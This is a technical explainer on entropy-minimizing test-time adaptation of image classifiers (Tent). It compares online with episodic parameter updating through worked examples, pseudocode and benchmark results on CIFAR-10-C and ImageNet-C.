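# Online and episodic updating in entropy-minimizing test-time adaptation

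## Background: adapting a classifier by making its predictions more confident

Test-time adaptation techniques update a trained model while it is in use, to keep it accurate on inputs unlike its training data. *Fully* test-time adaptation uses only the model's parameters and the unlabelled inputs it receives. The best-known form, entropy minimization, applies to image classifiers, which assign a probability to each class on a fixed list. It uses gradient descent to adjust a small set of parameters so that the probabilities concentrate on fewer classes. This lowers their entropy, the usual measure of how spread out they are.

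### Distribution shift, and why the labels are missing

A classifier's measured accuracy holds for inputs from the same distribution as its training set, but that distribution often changes in use. A hospital may buy a different X-ray scanner, dirt may collect on an inspection camera, or a self-driving car may meet a sandstorm. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues observe in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (2020) that such disturbances often persist over many inputs in a row, so a model can adapt to them.

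Maharana, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision*, sort shifts by which part of the joint distribution of inputs x and labels y has changed. Under covariate shift the inputs change while the correct label for any given input stays the same:

p_source(x) ≠ p_target(x), but p_source(y | x) = p_target(y | x)

Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the relationship between inputs and labels stays the same, as when a model has to recognize cars in fog. Under label shift, the mix of classes changes, as when developers train a screening model on equal numbers of healthy and diseased patients and a clinic then uses it in a region where the disease is common. Work on entropy minimization mostly addresses covariate shift, though a changing mix of classes can also disrupt the method.

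Collecting labelled examples of the new conditions and retraining the model is often impractical, as Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020) explain in *Tent*, the paper that set the pattern for the field. When new data first arrives, nobody has had time to collect and label it, and the model must keep making predictions. The original training data may also be unavailable, because the developer distributed the model without it for reasons of bandwidth, privacy or profit. Even a user who has the data may lack the computing power to process it again during use. Yet without adaptation, the model may be too inaccurate to serve its purpose.

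Two older approaches prepare a classifier for new data before deployment. Domain generalization trains on several kinds of data in the hope of covering the new kind, and domain adaptation trains on labelled source data and unlabelled target data. Both leave the model frozen, as Maharana and colleagues point out, so it cannot recover if conditions change in ways its developers did not anticipate.

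### Entropy as the objective

For a prediction that gives probability p_c to class c, the Shannon entropy is

H = −Σ_c p_c log p_c

A prediction's entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, log C, when C classes share it equally. Suppose a classifier has three classes, cat, dog and fox, in that order. With natural logarithms, the prediction (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) has entropy 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32 = 1.03, close to the maximum of 1.10. The more confident prediction (0.8, 0.15, 0.05) has entropy 0.61. The formula does not use the true label, so (0.05, 0.15, 0.8), which favours fox instead of cat, also has entropy 0.61.

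The network produces a raw score for each class, then converts the scores to probabilities. The derivative of H with respect to the score of class k is −p_k(log p_k + H). For (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) the three derivatives are −0.17, +0.05 and +0.12, so a gradient descent step raises the score for cat and lowers the other two. In general, the step raises the score of any class whose probability exceeds e^−H, here 0.36, which reinforces the existing prediction. If the picture shows a dog, a step computed from that picture alone makes the wrong prediction more confident.

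Minimizing the entropy of a single prediction has a trivial solution: assign all the probability to the class that is already ahead. Wang and colleagues therefore minimize the mean entropy over a batch of inputs, using parameters shared by all of them, so a change that suits one input must also suit the others. This makes a trivial solution harder to reach but still possible, because a model that assigns every input to the same class with full confidence also has zero entropy. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) reports that online entropy minimization tends towards this state, the extreme case of collapse. *No Frames, Just Frequencies* (2026), which builds on the same method for smart glasses, avoids the problem by replacing entropy with a supervised loss. It can do so only because its host computer synthesizes the corrupted batches from stored, labelled images.

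### What a normalization layer does

A deep network transforms a picture through many layers, each of which outputs a set of feature maps called channels. Between them sit normalization layers. The kind that matters most here is batch normalization, which Ioffe and Szegedy introduced in *Batch Normalization* (2015) to speed up training. It applies two operations to every channel:

1. Standardize: x̄ = (x − μ) / σ
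2. Scale and shift: x′ = γ x̄ + β

Here μ and σ are the channel's mean and standard deviation, its *normalization statistics*. The scale γ and shift β are its *affine parameters*, which Ioffe and Szegedy added because standardizing a layer's inputs can restrict what the layer can represent. With γ = σ and β = μ, the layer returns its input unchanged.

During training, the layer computes μ and σ from each small batch. After training, it uses fixed values that summarize the whole training set, so that the output for an image depends only on that image. Under a shift, these fixed values are wrong. Suppose a channel had mean 2 and standard deviation 1 over the training images, and fog changes these to mean 3 and standard deviation 0.5. An activation of 3.5 then standardizes to 1.5 with the stored statistics, but to 1.0 with the statistics of the foggy images. With γ = 1.2 and β = 0.1, the next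 layer receives 1.9 instead of 1.3, and errors like this pass through every later layer.

Entropy-minimizing adaptation estimates μ and σ from each test batch during the forward pass, with no gradient or learning rate, then updates γ and β by gradient descent on the entropy during the backward pass. These affine parameters make up less than 1% of the model's parameters, and the rest stay fixed. Wang and colleagues updated so few parameters for both speed and stability, since the model's parameters hold the only remaining information about the training data. In their ablations, updating all the parameters never beat the unadapted model, and updating only the last layer helped at first but did harm as optimization continued.

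### The benchmarks

Most of the evidence comes from two collections of deliberately damaged pictures. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, took the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a set with 1,000 classes, and applied 15 types of corruption:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
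- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each corruption type comes in five severities, so ImageNet-C has 75 test conditions. CIFAR-10-C applies the same corruptions to the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and CIFAR-100-C does the same for CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. The rules allow training on ordinary images and discourage training on the corruptions.

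Papers often report ImageNet-C results as mean corruption error (mCE). For each of the 15 corruption types, they sum a model's error rates over the five severities and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an early network. The mCE is the average of these 15 ratios, scaled so that AlexNet scores 100, so it is not the percentage of images a model misclassifies. ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, has an mCE of 76.7. It misclassifies 23.9% of clean ImageNet images, and its accuracy on the corrupted images is 39.2%.

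### Tent, and the baseline that needs no gradient

Wang and colleagues called their method Tent, for test entropy. For each batch, the network standardizes with the batch's own statistics and makes predictions. Tent then computes the mean entropy of those predictions and takes one gradient step on every γ and β. By default, it returns the predictions before the step, so each update benefits only later batches.

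Without its gradient step, Tent reduces to the *statistics-only baseline*, often called BN adaptation, which recomputes μ and σ on each test batch and changes nothing else. Two groups published it at about the same time in 2020. On ImageNet-C, Schneider and colleagues lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7 to 62.2 and raised its accuracy from 39.2% to 50.7%. Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, reached an mCE of 60.28 with what they describe as a one-line code change.

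The baseline needs enough images to estimate the statistics. When Schneider and colleagues discarded the training statistics, they needed a batch of about 8 images to match the unadapted model, and the benefit levelled off between 16 and 32. For smaller batches, they mix the two sources, giving the statistics from a batch of n images weight n/(N + n) and the stored training statistics weight N/(N + n), where N is the number of images the stored statistics count as. With this mixing, adapting to even a single image lowered the mCE to 71.4.

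New normalization statistics do not always help. Nado and colleagues saw weaker results on more natural kinds of shift and on pre-trained models. Schneider and colleagues found that adaptation raised the mean corruption error (mCE) of a very large network, pre-trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, from 45.7 to 47.3.

Tent re-estimates the normalization statistics on test data as well as minimizing entropy, so any gain from entropy minimization has to be measured against a model that only re-estimates the statistics. Comparing Tent with the unadapted model would attribute the gains from both steps to entropy minimization. In the original experiments on CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity, the error was 40.8% without adaptation, 17.3% with new statistics and 14.3% with Tent, so the new statistics accounted for 23.5 of the 26.5 points of improvement. On CIFAR-100-C, the corresponding errors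 were 67.2%, 42.6% and 37.3%. Tent's margin over new statistics alone was largest on ImageNet-C, where it had 44.0% error with online updates, compared with 49.9%.

Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, repeated the comparison on all 75 conditions of CIFAR-10-C, using a 28-layer wide residual network and batches of 200. They started each condition with a fresh copy of the model and carried the affine parameters from batch to batch within that condition. The table below gives mean accuracy in per cent, and its last column is the difference between the previous two columns.

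| Severity | Unadapted | Statistics only | Tent | Added by the entropy step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.90 | 90.37 | 90.87 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 81.34 | 88.33 | 89.12 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 74.92 | 86.50 | 87.55 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 67.64 | 83.38 | 84.79 | 1.41 |
| 5 | 56.49 | 79.56 | 81.42 | 1.86 |

Over the whole grid, new statistics gained 12.17 points and Tent gained 13.29. The confidence intervals overlap heavily, and Guha Majumdar and Saha decline to rank the methods. That may be too cautious, because the intervals mostly reflect differences among the 75 conditions, while the methods ran on identical batches and Tent came out ahead at every severity. Tent seems more likely to have a small real advantage that grows with severity. Both methods did worse than the unadapted model in 6 or 7 of the 75 conditions, nearly all of them mild changes in brightness, fog, contrast or focus where the unadapted model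 already scored at least 90%. The losses followed almost the same pattern with and without the gradient, which suggests that the noisy batch statistics cause most of them.

Vision transformers use layer normalization instead of batch normalization. Layer normalization standardizes each input by itself and stores no training-set statistics, so there are none to correct and the whole gain must come from γ and β. In *MixTTA*, Jung, Kim and Lee (2026) measured the average accuracy of a vision transformer on ImageNet-C at severity 5. It was 31.6% without adaptation and 51.2% with Tent, although on frost Tent lowered accuracy from 26.6% to 21.2%. Four later methods in the same test, EATA, SAR, DeYO and ReCAP, filter or reweight the inputs or change the loss, and reach between 56.7% and 64.0%. All four still update only γ and β. Jung and colleagues object that scaling and shifting channels one at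 a time cannot repair changes in how channels vary together. Adding a small module that mixes channels raised Tent's average to 55.2%.

### Confidence and correctness

Lower entropy tends to go with lower error because a network usually makes its most confident predictions on inputs that resemble its training data, and it classifies those inputs best. Low entropy doesn't guarantee low error, though, because entropy measures only how concentrated a prediction is, and a confident wrong prediction can have entropy as low as a confident right one.

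Wang and colleagues found that predictions with lower entropy were more often correct on CIFAR-100-C. They also found that Tent's changes in entropy were only weakly related to its changes in the supervised loss, with a rank correlation of 0.22 across the 75 conditions.

In *The Entropy Enigma*, Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) trace Tent's accuracy gain to changes in the network's internal representations. Early steps gather the test images into tighter clusters close to where the training images of each class lie. After many more steps the clusters drift away from those positions, and accuracy drops while the clusters go on tightening. Reinforcing answers that were already right accounts for at most a small part of the gain. When Press and colleagues removed every image that the model initially classified correctly, 45% of the set, and adapted only on the misclassified images, accuracy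 on held-out images still rose by 10.5%, against 12.4% with nothing removed.

In *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026) give a clear case of lower entropy failing to indicate higher accuracy. They ran DeYO five times on the same zoom-blurred images, one image at a time, changing only the random seed. Final entropy was between 0.241 and 0.249 in all five runs, but accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%, and the run with the lowest entropy had the second-worst accuracy. The spread is probably smaller in ordinary use, since this was a single corruption in an unusually hard setting, with no batch to average over. Still, an operator who could see only the entropy could not have identified the most accurate run.

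### What happens to the parameters after each batch

Each update leaves the affine parameters γ and β slightly different from their trained values. Tent recomputes the normalization statistics for each batch, but γ and β need starting values for the next batch. Under *online updating*, they keep their values from the previous batch. Under *episodic updating*, the system first restores the trained values. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) lists reset against continual adaptation among the field's basic protocol choices and warns that continual protocols raise the risk of drift. Resetting, however, discards whatever the model learned about the current conditions from earlier batches.

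## The two update loops, step by step

Online and episodic updating differ in where one line of the algorithm sits. Write φ for all the scales γ and shifts β in the network, φ₀ for their trained values, and s for the optimizer's state, meaning whatever the gradient-descent routine keeps from its earlier steps. Tent's online loop is then:

```
φ ← φ₀,  s ← empty
for each batch x:
    p ← model(x; φ)              # μ and σ come from x itself
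    output p
    g ← gradient of the mean entropy of p with respect to φ
    φ, s ← optimizer_step(φ, s, g)
```

Episodic updating moves the first line inside the loop, so every batch starts from the trained values. It often takes several gradient steps per batch, here K of them:

```
for each batch x:
    φ ← φ₀,  s ← empty
    repeat K times:
        p ← model(x; φ)
        g ← gradient of the mean entropy of p with respect to φ
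        φ, s ← optimizer_step(φ, s, g)
    p ← model(x; φ)              # a further forward pass
    output p
```

The extra forward pass lets the answer for a batch benefit from the update computed on that batch, an order called *re-predict*. The online loop above uses *predict-first*, which outputs the answer before updating. Either loop can use either order, but the choice matters far more for the episodic one. *REALM* (Seto, Theobald and colleagues, 2024) defines the two modes in the same way.

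### What carries over from one batch to the next

| State | Online | Episodic |
|---|---|---|
| Scales γ and shifts β | Carry over | Return to their trained values |
| Optimizer state, such as momentum | Carries over | Starts empty |
| Normalization statistics μ and σ | New for each batch | New for each batch |
| All other weights | Never change | Never change |

Tent, as Wang and colleagues specify it, discards the running averages of μ and σ stored from training and uses each batch's own values, so neither mode carries statistics over from earlier batches. But all the images in a batch share one μ and σ, so the prediction for each image still depends on which others are in its batch, and resetting γ and β doesn't change this. *Back to the Source* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) combined all the ImageNet-C corruption types into one test and gave them a shared mean and variance. ResNet-50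 scored 10.3%, compared with 18.7% without adaptation.

An episodic reset must also clear the optimizer's state, which is easy to overlook. Wang and colleagues use gradient descent with momentum on ImageNet and the Adam optimizer on the smaller datasets. Momentum is a decaying sum of past gradients, and Adam also tracks an average of their squares. If a system restored γ and β but kept these quantities, gradients from earlier batches would still affect later updates. Clearing them also changes the step size. Adam's first step from an empty state moves every parameter by almost exactly the learning rate, even when its gradient is small, so a one-step episodic update with Adam uses little more than the gradient's sign.

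Later methods accumulate more state, which a full reset must also clear. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023), which resets the model at fixed intervals, keeps a running average of past predicted probabilities, and its loss gives zero weight to images whose predictions are too similar to that average. REALM optimizes two parameters of its loss function along with the model. Restoring only γ and β would not reset the running average or the loss parameters. *Subspace Alignment for Vision-Language Model Test-time Adaptation* (2026) reports results in what it calls an episodic setting, adapting to one input at a time, but its method uses a memory bank of features from recent test inputs. Earlier inputs can therefore still influence later predictions, which strictly episodic updating rules out.

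### One scale parameter over five batches

A classifier with two classes and a single adjustable scale is small enough to follow by hand. Let z be the input's standardized feature and let the probability of the first class be

p = sigmoid(γz)

The entropy of this prediction is H = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p). Its derivative with respect to p is log((1 − p)/p), which equals −γz, and the derivative of p with respect to γ is z p(1 − p). Multiplying the two gives

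dH/dγ = −γ z² p(1 − p)

For positive γ, the gradient is never above zero, so gradient descent raises γ whatever the sign of z. This moves the prediction further towards the class it already favours. With γ = 1 and z = 1, p is 0.731 and the gradient is −0.197. At a learning rate of 0.1, one step takes γ to 1.0197.

The classifier now receives five batches, each with a single input, z = 1. The table shows γ at the start of each online batch and the probability that each loop outputs.

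| Batch | Online: γ at start | Online, predict-first: p | Episodic, predict-first: p | Episodic, re-predict: p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.735 |
| 2 | 1.020 | 0.735 | 0.731 | 0.735 |
| 3 | 1.040 | 0.739 | 0.731 | 0.735 |
| 4 | 1.060 | 0.743 | 0.731 | 0.735 |
| 5 | 1.080 | 0.746 | 0.731 | 0.735 |

In the online loop, γ reaches 1.100 after the fifth update. In the episodic loop, each batch moves γ from 1 to 1.020, and the system restores it to 1 before the next batch. If the optimizer used momentum of 0.9 and the system restored γ without clearing the momentum, the second batch would move γ to 1.037 instead, because its step would include nine-tenths of the first batch's gradient.

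The online steps grow slightly, from 0.0197 to 0.0204, and would keep growing until γ reached about 1.54. After that they shrink, because p(1 − p) falls faster than γ rises, but they never change sign, so the loss never stops γ from rising. Press and colleagues found the same pattern in a real network that they adapted without resets on a long stream of slowly changing corruptions. The adapted weights in every layer kept growing long after accuracy had collapsed. The sharp growth came only after the collapse, so an operator could not use it as an early warning.

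In the example, changing γ never changes which class is ahead as long as γ stays positive, so the two loops differ only in confidence. A shift parameter β can also change the predicted class. With p = sigmoid(γz + β), the derivative of the entropy with respect to β is −(γz + β) p(1 − p). Take a batch of four inputs, three with z = 1 and one with z = −1, and start from γ = 1 and β = 0. One step raises β to 0.0098, and an input at z = −0.005 now falls in the first class instead of the second. In the online loop, further batches with the same imbalance move the boundary further, while episodic updating resets it to zero each time. In a deep network, changes to γ can also alter the predicted class, because later layers combine many channels.

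### Reading out the answer before or after the update

Wang and colleagues chose predict-first as Tent's default because it needs only one gradient per input and no repeated forward pass. This order has little downside in online updating, because each batch misses only the update computed on itself and benefits from all the earlier ones.

In an episodic loop with one step per batch, the gradient has no effect on the output under predict-first. The system restores φ₀, computes p from φ₀ and the batch's own statistics, outputs p, takes a step, and discards that step when the next batch arrives. Its output is therefore identical to that of the statistics-only baseline at any learning rate. In a vision transformer, where layer normalization has no batch statistics to re-estimate, the output is that of the unadapted model.

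Tent's released code works this way. A public copy of it, *tent.py*, which links to the original in its first line and adds support for group and layer normalization, has an `episodic` option that is off by default. With the option on, the code restores saved copies of the model and optimizer before each batch. At each step, it runs the model, computes the mean entropy and updates the parameters. It returns the outputs from the last step's forward pass, which were computed before that step's update. With the default of one step, episodic mode therefore reproduces the statistics-only baseline, but also computes a gradient that doesn't affect the outputs. With K steps, the outputs reflect K − 1 updates, so a run labeled "episodic, 10 steps" shows the effect of nine.

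Entropy minimization can therefore improve episodic predictions only with several steps or a further forward pass. If a published table shows different results for one-step "episodic Tent" and for statistics alone, the two runs must differ in something else, most likely in the order of prediction and update.

Papers that report episodic gains meet the condition. For semantic segmentation, where a network classifies every pixel, Wang and colleagues adapted to each image separately with 10 iterations. In *SLM-TTA*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) adapted a 5.6-billion-parameter model that takes speech and text as input. For each batch of five recordings, they took one, three or five steps from the original parameters, then generated the answers with the updated model. Their error rate in transcribing noisy speech fell from 5.83% to 5.47% after a single entropy step. Under Tent's default order,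 that step could not have changed the transcripts, because the model would have generated them before the update. The adjusted parameters also included some convolutional layers in the audio encoder, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of adapting normalization layers.

Re-predicting requires extra computation and also makes the user wait for the gradient step, which predict-first runs after answering. *Tempora* (Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo, 2026) distinguishes work that delays an answer from work that follows the answer and delays the next batch.

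### The reset interval

If a method updates the parameters once per batch and restores them every T batches, T = 1 is episodic updating and infinite T is online updating. The prediction for the jth batch of each interval reflects j − 1 updates with predict-first and j with re-predict. The averages over an interval are (T − 1)/2 and (T + 1)/2 updates, respectively.

At T = 1, a prediction draws on an average of 0 updates if the model predicts before updating and 1 if it updates first. The first case is equivalent to the statistics-only baseline. At T = 1,000, the interval Press and colleagues chose for RDumb, the averages are 499.5 and 500.5, so the order hardly matters. With batches of 64, that interval spans 64,000 images. With a longer interval, the average prediction draws on more updates, but the errors in those updates also have more chances to build up.

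How often a method resets the model can matter more than which loss it minimizes. MEMO minimizes the entropy of a model's averaged prediction over several altered copies of one image and, according to Gao and colleagues, resets after each input. Seto and colleagues ran MEMO without the reset on noisy CIFAR-10 images, one at a time, and the model soon predicted the same class for every image. The same happened with Tent. The noise stayed the same throughout the test, so online updating can collapse even when the stream doesn't change. The result is weak evidence about large batches, though, because adapting to single images is the hardest setting for online updating.

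### The resets in the standard benchmark

Most reported "online" results come from runs that reset the model periodically. In the usual ImageNet-C protocol, as Press and colleagues point out, a method adapts to each combination of corruption and severity separately, starting from the trained weights each time. Each combination has 50,000 images, or 782 batches of 64, so the reset interval is 782 batches, and a run over all 75 combinations resets 74 times. The CIFAR-10-C comparison by Guha Majumdar and Saha has a reset interval of 50 batches.

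These restorations also come exactly when one corruption ends and the next begins, because the benchmark stores the conditions separately. A system in use can match this timing only if someone or something signals the change. A hospital knows the day on which it installs a new scanner and could restore the model that morning. An inspection camera that slowly collects dirt has no clear moment for a reset, and a car driving into fog has one only if something detects the fog. Ordinary online scores therefore measure how updates accumulate under a stationary shift, with a reset at every change. When Press and colleagues joined the fifteen corruptions into one stream and removed the resets, Tent's average accuracy fell below that of the unadapted model.

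The protocol is still useful for showing how well a method handles one shift, without mixing in the effects of the order in which shifts arrive. Sreeram and colleagues keep it so that readers can compare their results with earlier ones. It can also disadvantage methods built for other conditions. LAME, which was designed for streams whose images are not independent of one another, did worse than the unadapted model in all 240 of Sreeram and colleagues' timed tests on shuffled images. Scores from this protocol can mislead readers who take them as forecasts for a system that nobody resets.

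"Episodic" and "online" each have more than one meaning, which makes that mistake easy. Sreeram and colleagues call the protocol *episodic evaluation* because each corruption is an independent episode, and *Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Under Computational Time Constraints* (2023) uses "episodic" for adapting to one corruption at a time. Results labeled "episodic" can therefore come from online updating, with parameters that carry over for hundreds of batches. The 2023 paper uses "online" for a test in which the data stream continues even if a slow method has not finished. Sreeram and colleagues use it for any system that must make predictions for each batch before it sees the next, so an episodic loop also counts as online under their definition.

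### Offline adaptation

In *offline adaptation*, the system first updates the model on the whole test set and then runs every input through the final parameters. It may pass over the data several times before it answers. Wang and colleagues include this mode alongside online updating, and their CIFAR results come from it, because the older methods in that comparison also adapt offline. On ImageNet-C, adapting offline instead of online lowered the error from 44.0% to 42.3%. (Sreeram and colleagues use "offline" differently, for any evaluation that puts no limit on computing time.)

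A system that must answer as inputs arrive cannot work offline, but comparing the two modes shows how much accuracy online updating loses by answering early batches with barely adapted parameters. Wang and colleagues ran both modes on a classifier that had learned digits from photographs of house numbers and now had to read handwritten ones. The unadapted model had 18.2% error, and new normalization statistics alone reduced it to 15.7%. One pass over the test set with online updates gave 12.5%, and one pass followed by fresh predictions for every image gave 10.0%. After ten passes the two modes were nearly level, at 8.4% and 8.2%, presumably because by then another pass changed the parameters very little.

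## What accumulation gains while the shift stays the same

If every image in a stream comes from the same camera with the same dirty lens, one correction to γ and β would suit the whole stream. Each batch of 64 images is a small sample, so it gives only a rough estimate of that correction. Online updating adds these estimates together, and episodic updating does not.

### Why small steps add up

Write the entropy gradient for batch t as g_t = ḡ + ε_t. Here ḡ is the average gradient over all images from the shifted distribution, and ε_t is the part that depends on which images landed in that batch. If the parameters stay close enough to their starting point that ḡ hardly changes, T steps with learning rate η move them by

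φ_T − φ₀ = −ηTḡ − η(ε₁ + … + ε_T)

The shared part grows in proportion to T. The batch-specific parts partly cancel, so their sum typically grows only in proportion to √T.

Suppose a single parameter has a mean gradient ḡ = 0.2, batch noise with a standard deviation of 1, and a learning rate of 0.01. One step moves the parameter by −0.002 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.01, so it moves in the wrong direction about 42% of the time. A hundred steps, each on a different batch, move it by −0.2 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1, so it ends up moving in the wrong direction about 2% of the time.

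A hundred steps on the *same* batch don't have this effect. The noise is identical at every step, so it doesn't cancel. The average move is again −0.2, but the noise is now 1.0, and the direction is still wrong 42% of the time. An episodic loop therefore can't make up for missing batches by taking more steps. The extra steps lower the entropy of that batch, but partly by making its wrong predictions more confident.

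Accumulation removes noise but not bias. The average gradient ḡ points towards lower entropy, which does not always mean lower error. When it doesn't, online updating still follows the entropy gradient just as reliably, so there is reason to expect an early gain, but it may not last.

### Images that took no part in the updates

Accumulation helps only if a correction learned from some images also works on others. Wang and colleagues tested this by adapting on the target training set and then measuring error on the separate test set. Error on CIFAR-100-C was 34.2%, compared with 37.3% when adapting on the test images themselves. On the shift from house numbers to handwritten digits, it was 6.5%, compared with 8.2%.

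The training sets are five or six times larger than the test sets, so these drops alone don't prove that the correction transfers. The better evidence is that when Wang and colleagues cut the sets to equal size, adapting on other images from the same distribution worked about as well as adapting on the test images, with errors differing by less than 0.1%. The 3.1-point drop on CIFAR-100-C instead supports the claim that more images from one shift produce a better correction.

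### Both modes under the same conditions

The closest paired comparison is in *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which introduces the TTAB benchmark and reports results for Tent and other methods in both online and episodic modes. The experiments used a 26-layer residual network on CIFAR-10-C and a ResNet-50 on larger images, with the highest corruption severity and three random seeds.

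Both modes used oracle model selection, which relies on the test labels. In the episodic protocol, the system takes up to 50 steps on each batch, or 25 on the large datasets, keeps the parameters from every step, and uses the labels to pick the best set. The starting parameters are among the candidates, so the system can always fall back on the statistics-only predictions.

In online mode, the same procedure raised accuracy over the first several batches and then lowered it quickly, because the parameters that best suited one batch were a poor starting point for the next. Zhao and colleagues therefore also searched a grid of learning rates and step counts and reported the best combination. Their main text describes the online protocol as combining the grid with the batch-by-batch choice, but a figure caption in the appendix describes online runs that use the grid alone. An operator without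 labels could not make either choice, so the scores for both modes are upper estimates.

The table gives error in per cent. Its last two columns subtract Tent's error from the statistics-only error.

| Test set | Unadapted | Statistics only | Tent, episodic | Tent, online | Entropy step, episodic | Entropy step, online |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 44.3 | 27.5 | 26.9 | 21.7 | 0.6 | 5.8 |
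| CIFAR-100-C | 68.7 | 56.5 | 54.6 | 49.9 | 1.9 | 6.6 |
| ImageNet-C | 82.4 | 72.3 | 70.3 | 61.9 | 2.0 | 10.4 |
| PACS | 39.5 | 27.6 | 26.1 | 22.7 | 1.5 | 4.9 |
| OfficeHome | 39.2 | 39.6 | 38.4 | 37.6 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 12.8 | 19.0 | 18.6 | 17.9 | 0.4 | 1.1 |

In PACS and OfficeHome the shift is a change of style, for example from photographs to sketches or clip art. CIFAR-10.1 contains roughly 2,000 new images, collected years after CIFAR-10 by people who tried to keep the shift as small as possible.

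On CIFAR-10-C, new normalization statistics account for 97% of episodic Tent's improvement over the unadapted model. The entropy step contributes the remaining 0.6 points, even though the best stopping point for each batch was chosen using the labels. With online updating, the entropy step contributes about a quarter of the improvement on CIFAR-10-C and half of it on ImageNet-C.

The online gain on CIFAR-10-C is probably larger than an operator would see without labels to tune on. Guha Majumdar and Saha, who did not tune on labels, found that the entropy step added 1.86 points at the same severity. They also used a different network and batches of 200, which allowed only 50 updates per condition, so tuning may not explain the whole difference. Still, their online gain is three times the episodic gain that Zhao and colleagues obtained by tuning on labels.

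Online updating tends to lead episodic updating by more on longer streams. The lead is 0.7 points on the 2,000 images of CIFAR-10.1, about 5 points on the 10,000 images in each CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C condition, and 8.4 points on the 50,000 images in each ImageNet-C condition. The style datasets follow this pattern less closely, with a lead of 3.4 points on PACS, which has about 2,500 images per style, and 0.8 points on OfficeHome, which has about 3,900. The test sets also differ in the kind and size of the shift, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of stream length.

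All of this assumes a shuffled stream. When Zhao and colleagues ran Tent on CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C streams whose neighbouring images tended to share a class, both online and episodic updating did much worse than no adaptation.

### When the shift is too small to need correcting

On CIFAR-10.1, both modes of Tent do worse than the unadapted model. The new batch statistics raise the error by 6.2 points, and the entropy step then lowers it by 0.4 points in episodic mode and 1.1 online. CIFAR-10.1 images closely resemble the training set, so the increase presumably comes from noise in the batch statistics, as it seems to on the mildest CIFAR-10-C corruptions. Wang and colleagues also found no improvement from Tent on CIFAR-10.1 or on ImageNetV2, a similar remake of the ImageNet test set.

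Some other methods in TTAB do better on CIFAR-10.1 with resets. SHOT combines entropy minimization with a term that encourages varied predictions, and it updates most of the network. It had 11.8% error in episodic mode, a point better than no adaptation, but 14.8% online. SAR, another variant of entropy minimization, had 17.1% error in episodic mode and 18.0% online. Both methods did better online on the corruption benchmarks. A fixed shift therefore favors online updating only if it is large enough for the accumulated correction to outweigh the accumulated errors.

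### Networks that don't use batch statistics

Zhao and colleagues also tested vision transformers with layer normalization and residual networks with group normalization, which standardizes groups of channels within each image. In these networks, any gain must come from γ and β. The table shows average error in per cent at severity 5.

| Network and test set | Unadapted | Tent, episodic | Tent, online |
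|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer (base), ImageNet-C | 66.9 | 66.1 | 43.3 |
| Vision transformer (small), CIFAR-10-C | 14.2 | 12.6 | 8.1 |
| ResNet-50 with group normalization, ImageNet-C | 70.4 | 69.9 | 76.8 |
| ResNet-26 with group normalization, CIFAR-10-C | 30.9 | 30.0 | 36.8 |

Episodic Tent lowered the error by between 0.5 and 1.6 points on all four.

Online Tent had far larger effects than episodic Tent, both good and bad. It lowered the base transformer's error by 23.6 points and beat episodic Tent on all 15 corruption types for both transformers. More recent tests show gains of roughly the same size. In 2026, Jung and colleagues reported that Tent added 19.6 points of accuracy to a vision transformer on ImageNet-C.

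Online Tent collapsed on both group-normalized networks, although each corruption stayed fixed throughout its stream. On the ResNet-26, it did worse than the unadapted model on glass blur, pixelation and all three kinds of noise, the five corruptions on which the unadapted model had more than 40% error. It raised the error on Gaussian noise from 56.1% to 86.4%, but lowered the error on zoom blur from 25.1% to 16.4%.

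This fits the earlier point about bias. The accumulated steps strengthen the model's confident predictions, which helps if most of them are right and hurts if too many are wrong. But initial error can't be the whole explanation, since the base transformer's error on Gaussian noise started at 74% and fell to 50.5%. The ResNet-50 doesn't show a clean threshold in initial error either. Online Tent lowered its error under contrast changes from 69.1% to 63.9% but raised its error on frost from 57.7% to 81.6%.

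A smaller learning rate might have prevented some of these collapses, because Zhao and colleagues say that the hyperparameters in this appendix follow common practice, so they may not have had the label-based tuning of the main results. The loss also matters. SAR, which skips high-entropy images and looks for parameters where small changes barely affect the entropy, brought the group-normalized ResNet-50 to 58.0% error online, compared with 69.5% in episodic mode. It still had over 90% error on glass blur and elastic distortion.

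### The same comparison without labels

In *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2022) introduced EATA, a method that filters the images it learns from, and also reported results for "Tent (episodic)". They ran both online and episodic Tent on a ResNet-50 with batches of 64 and Tent's standard ImageNet learning rate of 0.00025. On ImageNet-C, they list two forward passes and one backward pass per image for episodic Tent, which matches a single update followed by a new prediction.

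Online Tent had lower error than episodic Tent on all 15 corruption types at severity 5, with gaps from 3.1 points on brightness to 16.0 on motion blur. Average error was 57.4% for online and 69.4% for episodic. With milder corruption, the gap shrank to 6.1 points at severity 2 and 3.5 at severity 1. On ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 paintings, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet classes, error was 63.8% without adaptation, 61.0% with episodic Tent and 57.7% with online Tent.

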